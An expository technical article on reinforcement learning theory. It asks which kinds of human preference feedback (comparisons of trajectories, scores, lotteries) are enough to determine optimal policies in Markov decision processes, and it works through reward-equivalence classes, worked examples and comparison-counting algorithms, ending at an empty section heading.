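# Which kinds of preference feedback suffice to compute optimal policies in Markov decision processes

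## Markov decision processes and the comparisons people can give

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a task in which a decision-maker chooses an action at each step and chance partly determines what follows. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, uses this model. The model includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen in a step. The goal is to choose actions that make the total reward as large as possible on average.

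Those numbers are often hard to write down. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to driving and robotics, where users can struggle both to specify a numerical reward and to demonstrate the behaviour they want. Comparisons are easier to give, since a passenger who doesn't know how many points to deduct for a hard stop can still tell which of two rides was better. Preference-based reinforcement learning is the attempt to train systems from such judgments. This approach is now routine for language models. According to *GOPO* (2026), a paper on training such models from ranked answers, developers typically fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

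A comparison shows which of two options a person prefers, but not by how much. The strength of the preference doesn't matter in some tasks, but in others the optimal policy depends on it. Even in some problems with a single choice, no number of correct comparisons between outcomes is enough to determine the best action.

### The model and its parts

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue what different kinds of feedback reveal about a reward function. They define a Markov decision process by six things:

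- a finite set of states, the situations that can arise;
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a starting distribution $\mu_0$, the chance that the task begins in each state;
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a number for each step from $s$ by way of $a$ to $s'$;
- a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the factor by which a reward shrinks for every step it lies in the future.

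"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment. The reward is not part of the environment, because two people can want different things in the same one.

Here is about the smallest example in which chance matters. The task begins in state $s_0$, which offers two actions. The safe action pays $b$ and ends the episode. The risky action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and also ends it. The reward function can give the same risky action two different payments because it depends on the next state: there is a "win" state and a "lose" state, and the action leads to each with probability ½. This example will return several times, with $b$ as the number that only the person knows. Published impossibility proofs use the same pattern, among them those of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and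 colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*

A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state. The example has three of them: safe, risky with a win, risky with a loss. A trajectory fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards,

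$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late counts as 0.81. In the example every reward arrives on the first step, so the discount has no effect and the three returns are simply $b$, 1 and 0.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Only one state in the example calls for a decision, so a policy there boils down to one number $p$, the probability of taking the risky action. The expected return of a policy, written $J$, is its average return over everything that chance can do: the draw of the starting state, the outcomes of the actions, and any randomness in the policy itself. For the example,

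$$J(p) = (1-p)\,b + p\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0\right) = (1-p)\,b + \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Since $J$ is a straight line in $p$, the best policy sits at one end of the line: always safe if $b$ exceeds ½, always risky if $b$ is below it. (At exactly ½ every policy is optimal.)

Larger tasks need more bookkeeping. Let $V_\star(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state $s$ onwards, and $Q_\star(s,a)$ the expected return of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The two quantities determine each other:

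$$Q_\star(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\star(s')\right], \qquad V_\star(s) = \max_a Q_\star(s,a).$$

Value iteration, a standard algorithm, starts from any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the first equation, takes the maximum over actions, and repeats until the numbers settle. An optimal policy then takes an action with the highest $Q_\star$ in each state. The difference $Q_\star(s,a) - V_\star(s)$ is the advantage of the action over optimal play: zero for an optimal action, negative for every other. (An action has an advantage relative to any policy, optimal or not, defined in the same way from that policy's own values.)

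Novoseller and colleagues call computing an optimal policy straightforward when the dynamics and rewards are known. The difficulty is getting the rewards, because only a person's own judgment contains them.

### What the algorithm knows

In the exact version of the question, an algorithm knows the environment, the starting distribution and the discount, but not the reward function. It can ask a person for any number of comparisons of some agreed kind. The person judges by the reward function and never errs, so every answer correctly names the better of two items or reports a tie. The algorithm must use these answers to produce a policy that is optimal under the hidden reward. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a paper on learning from comparisons alone, writes each answer as the sign of a difference in returns, $+1$, $0$ or $-1$.

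An algorithm can find an optimal policy without identifying the reward function. In the example, $b = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$ have the same optimal policy, so the algorithm does not need to tell them apart. Roughly, feedback suffices if any two reward functions that produce the same answers also lead to the same solution.

It is generous to assume that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and the discount. Novoseller and colleagues have their algorithm learn the transition probabilities along with the preferences. Knox and colleagues treat the discount as another unknown and show that comparisons of single steps by reward carry no information about it, while Skalse and colleagues take it as given. We assume the algorithm knows both so that, if it still fails, ignorance of the environment is not the reason.

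The assumption that a reward function underlies the judgments is also substantive. Wang and colleagues study both judgments of this sort and preferences that may not fit any reward function, for which "optimal policy" in the usual sense has no meaning.

### What people can compare, and by what standard

The items in a comparison can be of four kinds.

- Trajectory fragments: two finite pieces of behaviour, which may begin in the middle of a task.
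- Full trajectories from the start: two complete runs, each from a starting state onwards.
- Policies: two rules for acting in the same environment, each with all the runs it might produce.
- Lotteries over trajectories: two probability distributions over complete runs, for instance the safe run for certain against a 30% chance of the winning run and a 70% chance of the losing one.

Papers differ in which comparisons they allow, and the differences matter. Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, including empty ones, so a person can in effect report whether a single step is better than nothing. Knox and colleagues compare only fragments of equal length. For complete runs, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) requires both runs to begin in the same state, which rules out comparing runs from different starting states.

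Every policy produces a lottery, but some lotteries do not come from any policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to a neighbouring field, explains that choosing a policy amounts to choosing a distribution over trajectories that is compatible with the transition probabilities. In the example, a policy with risk probability $p$ wins with probability $p/2$ and loses with probability $p/2$, so the two chances are always equal. No policy therefore produces the 30–70 lottery in the list above, and a person who compares only policies cannot express an opinion about it.

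What the judgment rests on is a separate matter from what the person looks at, and there are three main candidates.

- Return: the person adds up the discounted rewards in a run or fragment, good and bad luck included.
- Expected return: the person averages over luck, which is the natural standard for policies and lotteries.
- Regret: the person asks how far the actions fell short of optimal ones, which Knox and colleagues define as the sum of the actions' advantages over optimal play with the sign reversed.

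Which of two runs counts as better can depend on the standard used to judge them. Let $b = 0.3$, so the risky action is optimal, and show a person the safe run next to a risky run that ended in a loss. The safe run has the higher return, 0.3 against 0, but the losing run has the lower regret, because its action was optimal and the safe action gave up 0.2 in expectation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes return within the fragment as the most common assumption about human judgments, and lists regret and the change in expected return over the fragment as alternatives. Comparisons of trajectories here use return unless a passage names another standard.

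Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that learn from people, works with pairwise comparisons, choices of the best among many items, rankings, and scaled comparisons. With unlimited error-free answers, the first three formats provide the same information, because one can assemble a ranking from pairwise answers and read off the best item. Scaled comparisons provide more than an order, because they let the person indicate how strongly they prefer one item to another.

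### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information is information about which of two items is better. Cardinal information also covers how large one difference is relative to another.

Suppose $b$ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Ask a person to compare the three trajectories of the example by return, and the answers are that winning beats safe and safe beats losing. They are the same answers for $b = 0.2$ and for $b = 0.8$. That is the ordinal information, all of it. The cardinal information is the position of the safe run on the scale from losing to winning:

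$$\frac{G(\text{safe}) - G(\text{lose})}{G(\text{win}) - G(\text{lose})} = \frac{b - 0}{1 - 0} = b.$$

The step from losing to safe is a quarter the size of the step from safe to winning when $b = 0.2$, and four times its size when $b = 0.8$. Once outcomes are random, the central problem is how this ratio affects the choice of action.

Doubling all three returns, or adding 5 to each, leaves the ratio unchanged. Cardinal information in this sense requires only that the sizes of gaps can be compared, without an absolute score or a natural unit. People can report it in more than one way. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer from a language model with another, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts.

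Their motivating example shows the same gap on a larger scale. Model B gives better answers than Model A on two prompts out of three, and each improvement is worth 0.2. On the remaining prompt, Model A avoids a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100. Model B therefore wins two of the three comparisons, although Model A's total value is higher by 99.6. Annotators in such a set-up compare responses, but the developer wants to choose between models. Each model is a policy, which is a rule that gives response probabilities for each prompt.

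### Why study perfect and unlimited comparisons

Real people make mistakes and get tired, but the ideal case of unlimited, error-free comparisons is the one to settle first, because if a kind of comparison is insufficient even then, collecting more of it won't help. Suppose two reward functions give the same answer to every possible comparison, but no policy is optimal for both. Any set of correct answers then fits both reward functions equally well. An algorithm that relies on those answers can't distinguish between the two, so any policy it returns will be suboptimal for at least one of them.

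Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm for training language models can always pick the most preferred feasible model from ordinal comparisons of responses, however large the dataset. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) allow unlimited computing power and unlimited noiseless comparisons, collected on demand. They still find that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective on which the result falls short of the best achievable one by a large factor. This factor grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of ways of answering that the model learned in pretraining.

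However, neither theorem carries over directly to Markov decision processes, because both depend on a model that cannot treat every prompt separately. If every conceivable model were feasible, the developer could pick the best response to each prompt from the ranking of responses alone, and would never have to weigh a medical error against a clumsy phrase. A policy in a Markov decision process can choose freely in each state, so if comparisons are not enough to find an optimal policy, the cause must lie in the task.

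Feedback that passes the ideal test can still fail in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that real datasets are finite and often small. Yu trained policies on a landing task with a language model as the judge. They landed far less often than policies trained on error-free comparisons, because early in training most pairs were near-tied failures, which the judge ranked little better than chance.

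Skalse and colleagues show that an ideal judge, who makes no mistakes, reveals less about the reward than one who makes random mistakes of a certain known form, with more mistakes when two returns are close. The frequency of these mistakes indicates how far apart the two returns are.

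## How to test whether a kind of feedback is enough

The rough criterion, that rewards with the same answers should lead to the same solution, becomes exact once the feedback and the wanted output are both functions of the reward. Skalse and colleagues set it up this way. Let $f$ take a reward function $R$ to everything a person would answer if $R$ were what they cared about. For comparisons of trajectories by return, $f(R)$ is the complete ranking of the trajectories. Let $g$ take $R$ to the output, for instance the set of optimal policies in a known environment. Then $f$ suffices for $g$ if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

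$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

This condition holds exactly when some rule $h$ turns feedback into output, so that $g(R) = h(f(R))$. If such a rule exists, equal feedback gives equal output. Conversely, if equal feedback always gives equal output, we can build the rule by picking, for each possible body of feedback, any reward that would have produced it and recording that reward's output. The choice of reward doesn't matter because all rewards that produce the same feedback have the same output.

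According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward compatible with the data and optimise it as if it were the true one. This is harmless when all rewards compatible with the data have the same optimal policies.

### Refuting sufficiency and proving it

A single pair of reward functions can show that a kind of feedback is not enough. In the example with one decision, $b = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ give the same ranking of trajectories but different optimal actions, so no algorithm can always find the optimal action from that ranking alone.

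A proof of sufficiency has to cover infinitely many pairs of reward functions. It helps to group reward functions that produce identical feedback, and to describe each group by the changes to a reward that don't alter the feedback. If none of those changes alter $g$ either, the feedback suffices.

The choice of $g$ matters because a developer usually needs only one optimal policy, not the complete set. At $b = 0.5$ every policy is optimal, and at $b = 0.6$ only the safe one is. Feedback that can't separate these two values therefore fails the test for the complete set, even though the safe policy is optimal in both cases. To show that feedback is too weak to find even one optimal policy, it is enough to show that it can't separate two values with no optimal policy in common, such as 0.2 and 0.8.

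For the single-policy task, though, checking pairs of rewards can't prove sufficiency. Suppose there is a single choice among three actions, and the reward functions (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) all fit the same feedback. Any two of them share an optimal action, but no action is optimal for all three. Letting $g$ be the whole set of optimal policies avoids this problem, since an algorithm that knows the set can return any member of it.

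### The changes to a reward

Skalse and colleagues use a small set of reward changes to describe what feedback leaves undetermined about the reward. Below, $R_1$ is the reward before a change and $R_2$ is the reward after it. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers come from the one-decision example with $b = 0.6$, where the risky action is worth 0.5 on average.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

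$$R_2 = c\,R_1, \qquad c > 0.$$

With $c = 10$ the payments become 6, 10 and 0. The safe action still leads, now by 6 to 5.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state. Every step then earns the discounted potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

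A run of two steps with rewards 1 and 3 and a discount of 0.9 has a return of $1 + 0.9 \cdot 3 = 3.7$. If the middle state is given a potential of 10 and the others 0, the rewards become 10 and −7, and the return is still $10 - 0.9 \cdot 7 = 3.7$.

Each step gains the potential of the state it enters and the next step loses it, so over a complete run only the starting state's potential remains, and the return falls by $\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can carry positive bonuses, but a policy's discounted bonuses always add up to the same amount, so no policy gains by looping.

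The potential must be 0 in states where an episode stops. If the winning and losing states in the example had a potential of 1, the risky action would gain an extra 0.9 that no later step cancels, so its value would be 1.4, above the safe action's 0.6.

If all starting states have the same potential $k$, shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every complete run, and Skalse and colleagues call it $k$-initial. If their potentials differ, two runs from different starting states can swap ranks even though the ranking of policies stays the same.

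*Successor redistribution* moves reward among the possible next states of an action and keeps the average the same:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Changing the risky action's rewards from 1 for a win and 0 for a loss to 3 and −2 would leave its average reward at 0.5.

Steps with probability zero don't enter the sum, so their rewards may take any value. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. A redistribution can change how trajectories compare without changing the optimal policy. For example, if a win and a loss both had a reward of 0.5, the safe run would beat the winning run, which it didn't do before.

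*Changes to unreachable transitions* alter the reward only for steps that no run from a starting state can contain:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') \quad \text{for every reachable step } (s,a,s').$$

We can add to the example a state that can't be reached from the start, with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 2. Raising the reward of 1 to 3 changes the best action in that state but doesn't change any policy's expected return from the start.

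*Monotone changes* keep the order of the single-step rewards and keep zeros at zero. For any two steps $x$ and $y$,

$$R_1(x) \le R_1(y) \iff R_2(x) \le R_2(y), \qquad R_1(x) = 0 \iff R_2(x) = 0.$$

If the safe reward drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the outcomes still rank loss, safe, win from worst to best, but the safe action's reward is now below the risky action's average of 0.5.

*Optimality-preserving changes* are the broadest family that leaves every state's best actions alone. $R_2$ belongs to it if some function $\Psi$, with a number for each state, satisfies

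$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality exactly for those actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Raise the safe payment from 0.6 to 0.9, and set $\Psi$ to 0.9 at the start and 0 at the end states. The safe action reaches 0.9 exactly and the risky action falls short with 0.5, so the change qualifies.

### Theorem 3.2

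*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates a converse from the 1999 work that any change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies, whatever the environment and original reward, must be potential shaping, up to positive scaling and an added constant. An algorithm that is given its environment can tolerate far more changes. Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows exactly which ones, since in a given environment two rewards have the same set of optimal policies if and only if an optimality-preserving change leads from one to the other.

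The definition may look as though it assumes what it should prove, but the proof does have work to do, because $\Psi$ starts out as an arbitrary function. Every state has at least one optimal action under $R_1$, so the inequality holds with equality for at least one action in each state. Hence

$$\Psi(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right].$$

This is the equation for the optimal values under $R_2$, and it has only one solution, so $\Psi$ must be $V_\star$ for $R_2$. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under $R_2$, and by definition they are also the optimal actions under $R_1$. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, then the optimal values under $R_2$ serve as $\Psi$.

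Checking a change therefore means finding a suitable $\Psi$. For potential shaping, $\Psi = V_1 - \Phi$ works, where $V_1$ and $Q_1$ are the optimal values under the old reward. The potentials of the next states cancel, so the left-hand side becomes $Q_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which equals $V_1(s) - \Phi(s)$ exactly when $a$ was optimal. Similar substitutions give the rest of the table.

| Change | Suitable $\Psi$ | Effect on the set of optimal policies |
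|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling by $c$ | $c\,V_1$ | None, in any environment |
| Potential shaping with $\Phi$ | $V_1 - \Phi$ | None, in any environment |
| Successor redistribution | $V_1$ | None, if the averages use this environment's probabilities |
| Unreachable transitions | None in general | Best actions can change, but only in unreachable states |
| Monotone changes | None in general | Can change the optimal policy from the start |

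The row on unreachable transitions matters because Theorem 3.2 concerns the best action in every state, including states that no run enters. A policy that only has to maximise expected return from the start can ignore those states. Skalse and colleagues treat this case in a separate theorem about the runs that optimal policies produce. The reward in states that an optimal policy could visit but avoids can also vary a good deal, but if it rises far enough, going there becomes optimal.

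Finding an optimal policy requires less information than finding the reward itself. Suppose a task has two decisions and no randomness, again with a discount of 0.9. In the first state, "stop" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while "go" gives 0 and leads to a second state. In the second state, "left" gives 2, "right" gives 0, and both end the task. The optimal policy is to choose "go" and then "left", for a return of 1.8.

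We can use the formula for optimality-preserving changes to build other reward functions with this optimal policy. We can choose any values for $\Psi$, say −5 at the start and 10 in the second state, and any positive shortfall for each inferior action, say 3 for "stop" and 0.1 for "right". The formula then gives rewards of 10 for "left", 9.9 for "right", −14 for "go" and −8 for "stop". This reward function is very different from the original, but going and turning left is still optimal, with a return of −5.

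To find the optimal policy, it is enough to know that "left" has a higher reward than "right" and that "go" followed by "left" has a higher return than "stop". Any four rewards that meet these two conditions give the same optimal policy, so we don't need to recover their actual values.

The policy order, the ranking of all policies by expected return, lies between these two demands. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two rewards give the same policy order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. In the task with two decisions, the only number left to learn is the ratio of the two shortfalls. This ratio is 0.8 to 2 under the original reward and 3 to 0.1 under the new one, so the policy order changes. Going and then turning right is worse than stopping under the original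 reward but better under the new one.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that reward functions that rank all policies the same way have the same optimal policies. This example shows that the reverse does not hold. A developer may still want the full ranking. Skalse and colleagues recommend caution here because practical training often stops short of the best policy, and the ranking of the other policies then matters.

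Even computing the difference in value between two policies doesn't require the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which works from observed behaviour, proves that any reward that solves its equations gives the correct differences, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount stay fixed. Answering questions about other transition probabilities or another discount requires recovering the true reward exactly.

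### The partial order of feedback types

We can use the same implication to compare two kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues write $f \le g$, and call $f$ no more ambiguous than $g$, when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Here $g$ can be another kind of feedback or a task, so one chart can show both. An arrow from $f$ to $g$ means that $g$ can be computed from $f$, so $f$ carries at least as much information about the reward as $g$.

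The reward function is at the top of the chart because everything else follows from it. Optimal policies and the runs they produce are near the bottom. In between are the $Q$-functions, the returns of complete runs and of fragments, comparisons with and without random errors, preferences over lotteries, and the behaviour of experts who are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

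The order is only partial because some pairs, such as $Q$-values and the returns of complete runs, have no arrow in either direction. When the risky action's payments change from 1 and 0 to 3 and −2, its $Q$-value stays at 0.5, but the return of the winning run triples. In the two-step run above, shaping left the return at 3.7 but lowered the $Q$-value of the second step from 3 to −7.

Because arrows chain together, if some feedback is too ambiguous for a task, anything computed from that feedback is too ambiguous as well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes this among the relationships that follow directly from the arrows. For example, a reward model fitted to comparisons can't contain information about the reward that the comparisons lacked, though it may generalise well for other reasons, such as the built-in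 tendencies of the network.

For a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the feedback types in the chart are enough to compute an optimal policy. They name one exception, noiseless comparisons, because these carry only ordinal information, which is insufficient in environments with random outcomes. Their proofs support a narrower claim. In some environments, no monotone change affects the noiseless ranking of fragments (their Theorem 3.10), yet monotone changes can alter the optimal policy. For the ranking of complete runs, they give only a partial list of undetectable changes (Theorem 3.11). Noiseless comparisons can therefore be insufficient in some environments, but the proofs leave open which ones.

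### Applying the test

For a new kind of feedback, the procedure has three steps.

1. Name the feedback. State which items the person judges, by what standard, and in which environment, so that every reward function has a definite $f(R)$.
2. Find the changes to the reward that leave $f(R)$ the same. One such change may be enough for a refutation, but a proof of sufficiency requires a complete list.
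3. Check each change against Theorem 3.2 by looking for a $\Psi$. If there is always one, the feedback suffices. If there is none for some reward, write down the old and the new reward and see whether they have an optimal policy in common. If they have none, the feedback can't guarantee even one optimal policy.

If a person gives every complete run an exact score, its return, then by Theorem 3.7 of Skalse and colleagues the scores determine the reward up to two kinds of change: potential shaping with a potential of 0 at the starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions. Shaping passes the check, and unreachable transitions don't affect expected return from the start. Combinations need no separate test, because if two changes each preserve what the task requires whatever the original reward, applying one after the other preserves it too. Exact scores therefore suffice for a policy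 that is optimal from the start.

Suppose the person ranks single steps by reward and marks each one as good, bad or neutral. Every monotone change leaves these answers the same. Lowering $b$ from 0.6 to 0.3 is such a change, but the original and changed rewards have no optimal policy in common, so this feedback is not enough to compute an optimal policy.

Finding the complete list is usually the hard part. Lazzati and Metelli object that, except for simple feedback and simple tasks, the condition is difficult to verify. Researchers still do this analysis for new feedback formats. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) characterises the rewards that produce the same distribution of answers to a four-way comparison question, then works out which guarantees still hold despite the remaining ambiguity.

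### Limits of the test

The verdict is all or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the problem with a single choice among three actions and two rewards that both fit the feedback. One reward gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, the other $1 - \Delta$, 1 and 0. The optimal actions differ, so the feedback fails, however small $\Delta$ is. But always taking the first action costs at most $\Delta$. They propose to measure the loss under the worst reward that still fits, and to choose the policy that makes this loss as small as possible. For $\Delta = 0.1$, that policy takes the second action about one time in eleven, and its worst-case loss is about 0.09. (They themselves suggest mixing the two actions equally, but with these payments an equal mixture would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

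Such a measure is more useful when data is finite, because a short list of comparisons rarely passes the strict test. In a small driving simulation, Lazzati and Metelli gave their algorithm six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, and used it to estimate the difference in expected return between two policies. The true difference was 0.39, but the rewards consistent with the feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not determine which policy was better.

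The test doesn't account for how many queries it takes to collect the feedback, because it treats a ranking of all trajectories as a single object $f(R)$. Two actions and 20 steps already give more than a million action sequences, and a proof of sufficiency may not show which of them to compare.

Even when the feedback is sufficient, the rule $h$ may still be impractical to compute. Skalse and colleagues show that the ranking of fragments determines the ranking of complete runs, but their method requires comparing infinitely many, increasingly long openings of two runs, and they note that this is impractical. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles the narrower task of estimating the difference between two policies. The data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps, provided that some reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin.

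The test also assumes that people judge in the way $f$ describes. Suppose the task discounts by 0.9 per step, but the person ignores the discount. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives 1.05 one step later. The person prefers the later reward, and the algorithm chooses it too because it treats the answer as a judgment of discounted return. This choice is wrong, since the later reward is worth only 0.945 under the task's discount, and asking the person again won't correct it. Skalse and Abate extend the test to such cases. Let $f'$ be the way the person really answers and $f$ the way the algorithm assumes. The extended test requires that $f(R_1) = f'(R_2)$ imply that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent for the purpose at hand, and that every set of answers the person might give fit some reward under the assumed model.

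## Comparing trajectories when every action has a certain outcome

An environment is deterministic if every action in every state leads to one next state with probability 1, as in a sliding puzzle. In these environments, the order of trajectories determines an optimal policy for any reward function. Skalse and colleagues call such ordinal information insufficient when outcomes are random.

### Why the order is enough

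Take a deterministic policy $\pi$, one that names a single action in each state. From a starting state $s$, its first action leads to a known state, its action there leads to another, and so on. The policy therefore produces exactly one trajectory from $s$, which we can write $\xi(\pi, s)$. The only thing left to average over is the draw of the starting state:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_0(s)\, G(\xi(\pi, s)).$$

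A deterministic policy that takes an action with the highest $Q_\star$ in every state is optimal from every starting state. Its trajectory from each state therefore ranks at least as high as any other policy's. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so an algorithm that has the ranking can search them for one with this property. The policy it finds is optimal, because its trajectory from each starting state ranks at least as high as an optimal policy's.

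The argument depends only on the order of the returns, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves the best trajectory unchanged. In the two-decision task from the previous section, the returns were 1 for "stop", 1.8 for "go, left" and 0 for "go, right". If they were 1, 500 and −3 instead, the order would be the same and "go, left" would still be best.

Applying an increasing transformation to the rewards of single steps, however, can change which policy is optimal. If the reward for "left" drops from 2 to 1.05, it is still the highest of the four, so a person who ranks single steps gives the same answers as before. But going left now returns only $0.9 \cdot 1.05 = 0.945$, so stopping is best. Even when every action has a certain outcome, then, the person has to compare whole trajectories, or at least fragments long enough to show the trade-off.

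When every action has a certain outcome, we can find an optimal policy by comparing only trajectories that start in the same state, because a policy doesn't choose where the task begins. Suppose the possible returns are 5 and 6 from one starting state, and 100 and 200 from another. An optimal policy gets 6 from the first and 200 from the second, and comparing 6 with 100 wouldn't change it.

The best trajectory doesn't show which action is best in states it doesn't visit. If "stop" had a reward of 5, the best trajectory would end at once, and it wouldn't show whether to go left or right in the second state. That matters only if a fault could put the system in that state, or if the developer wants a sensible action in every state. In that case, the person also has to compare "go, left" with "go, right", or the two fragments that begin in the second state. If no run from the start can reach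 a state, the person has to compare fragments that begin there.

### Working backwards from the last step

If the task ends after a fixed number of steps $H$, the algorithm can work backwards from the last decision, so it needs only a small part of the complete ranking of trajectories.

The method relies on an identity that Skalse and colleagues use in one of their proofs. If a trajectory consists of a beginning $\alpha$ of $n$ steps followed by a continuation $\beta$, then

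$$G(\alpha + \beta) = G(\alpha) + \gamma^n\, G(\beta).$$

The returns of two trajectories with the same beginning therefore differ by $\gamma^n\,[G(\beta_1) - G(\beta_2)]$, because the shared rewards cancel. The sign of this difference depends only on the continuations, which gives the following algorithm.

1. Start with the last decision, at time $t = H - 1$, and go back one step at a time to $t = 0$.
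2. For each state $s$ that the task can reach at time $t$, choose any path of $t$ steps from a starting state to $s$.
3. For each action $a$, build a full trajectory: the path to $s$, then $a$, then the best continuation already found from the state that $a$ leads to.
4. Have the person compare these trajectories two at a time, keep the winner of each comparison, and store the final winner's action and continuation for $s$ at time $t$.

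The stored continuation is the best one, by induction backward from the last decision. At the last decision nothing follows the action, so the candidates include every possible continuation. For an earlier time $t$, suppose the stored continuations are best for all states at time $t+1$. Any continuation from $s$ begins with some action, and from the next state it can't do better than the continuation stored there. The best continuation from $s$ is therefore among the $|A|$ candidates that the person compared. If two candidates tie, the algorithm can keep either.

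Finding the best of $|A|$ candidates takes $|A| - 1$ comparisons, so the whole procedure takes at most

$$H\,|S|\,(|A| - 1).$$

The result can assign different actions to the same state at different times, because a plan that takes five steps to reach a good outcome is no use when only two steps are left. We count the time as part of the state so that the result fits the definition of a policy.

For $H = 10$, 20 states and 4 actions, the bound is $10 \cdot 20 \cdot 3 = 600$ comparisons. With a single starting state, the first decision arises in only one state, so the bound falls to 543. A knockout tournament over all $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ action sequences would instead take 1,048,575 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one sequence.

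Questions about different states at the same time step can go out together, but the algorithm has to wait for the answers before it can build the trajectories for the step before. The stored answers apply only to the environment for which it built them. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes a learning algorithm that also compares actions state by state and stage by stage, but from sampled trajectories.)

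### Tasks without a last step

Many Markov decision processes have no fixed end, and then there is no last decision to start from. The simplest remedy is to pretend that the task stops after $H$ steps, find the best plan for those steps, and act arbitrarily afterwards. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest reward that a single step can give. Over the first $H$ steps the plan does at least as well as an optimal policy. After that it loses at most $\Delta$ per step, so the total loss is at most

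$$\gamma^H\,\frac{\Delta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With a discount of 0.9 and $H = 10$, the bound is about $3.5\,\Delta$, which is too large to be useful. With $H = 100$, the bound is below $0.0003\,\Delta$, and the 20 states and 4 actions require at most 6,000 comparisons.

If $H$ is large enough, the first action of the best $H$-step plan is also optimal for the endless task. How large $H$ has to be depends on how much worse the second-best action is than the best one. Comparisons of trajectories don't provide this cardinal information, so the algorithm can't use them to determine when $H$ is large enough.

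An exact method exists if the person can judge infinite trajectories. In a finite deterministic environment, a deterministic policy's trajectory has a finite description, because the policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself. For example, "drive to the depot, then circle between the two warehouses for ever" describes a whole trajectory.

The algorithm starts with any deterministic policy. In each state, the person compares following the policy with taking some other action once and then following the policy, with the same path to that state again placed before both. Wherever the person prefers another action, the algorithm switches to the most preferred one. This is policy iteration with comparisons in place of calculated values. Each round of switches makes the policy better from some state and worse from none, so the algorithm must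 stop because there are finitely many policies. When no switch helps, the policy's values satisfy the equation for optimal values, so the policy is optimal. A round takes at most $|S|(|A| - 1)$ comparisons, or 60 in the example. The number of rounds depends on the task.

### When the past affects the ranking

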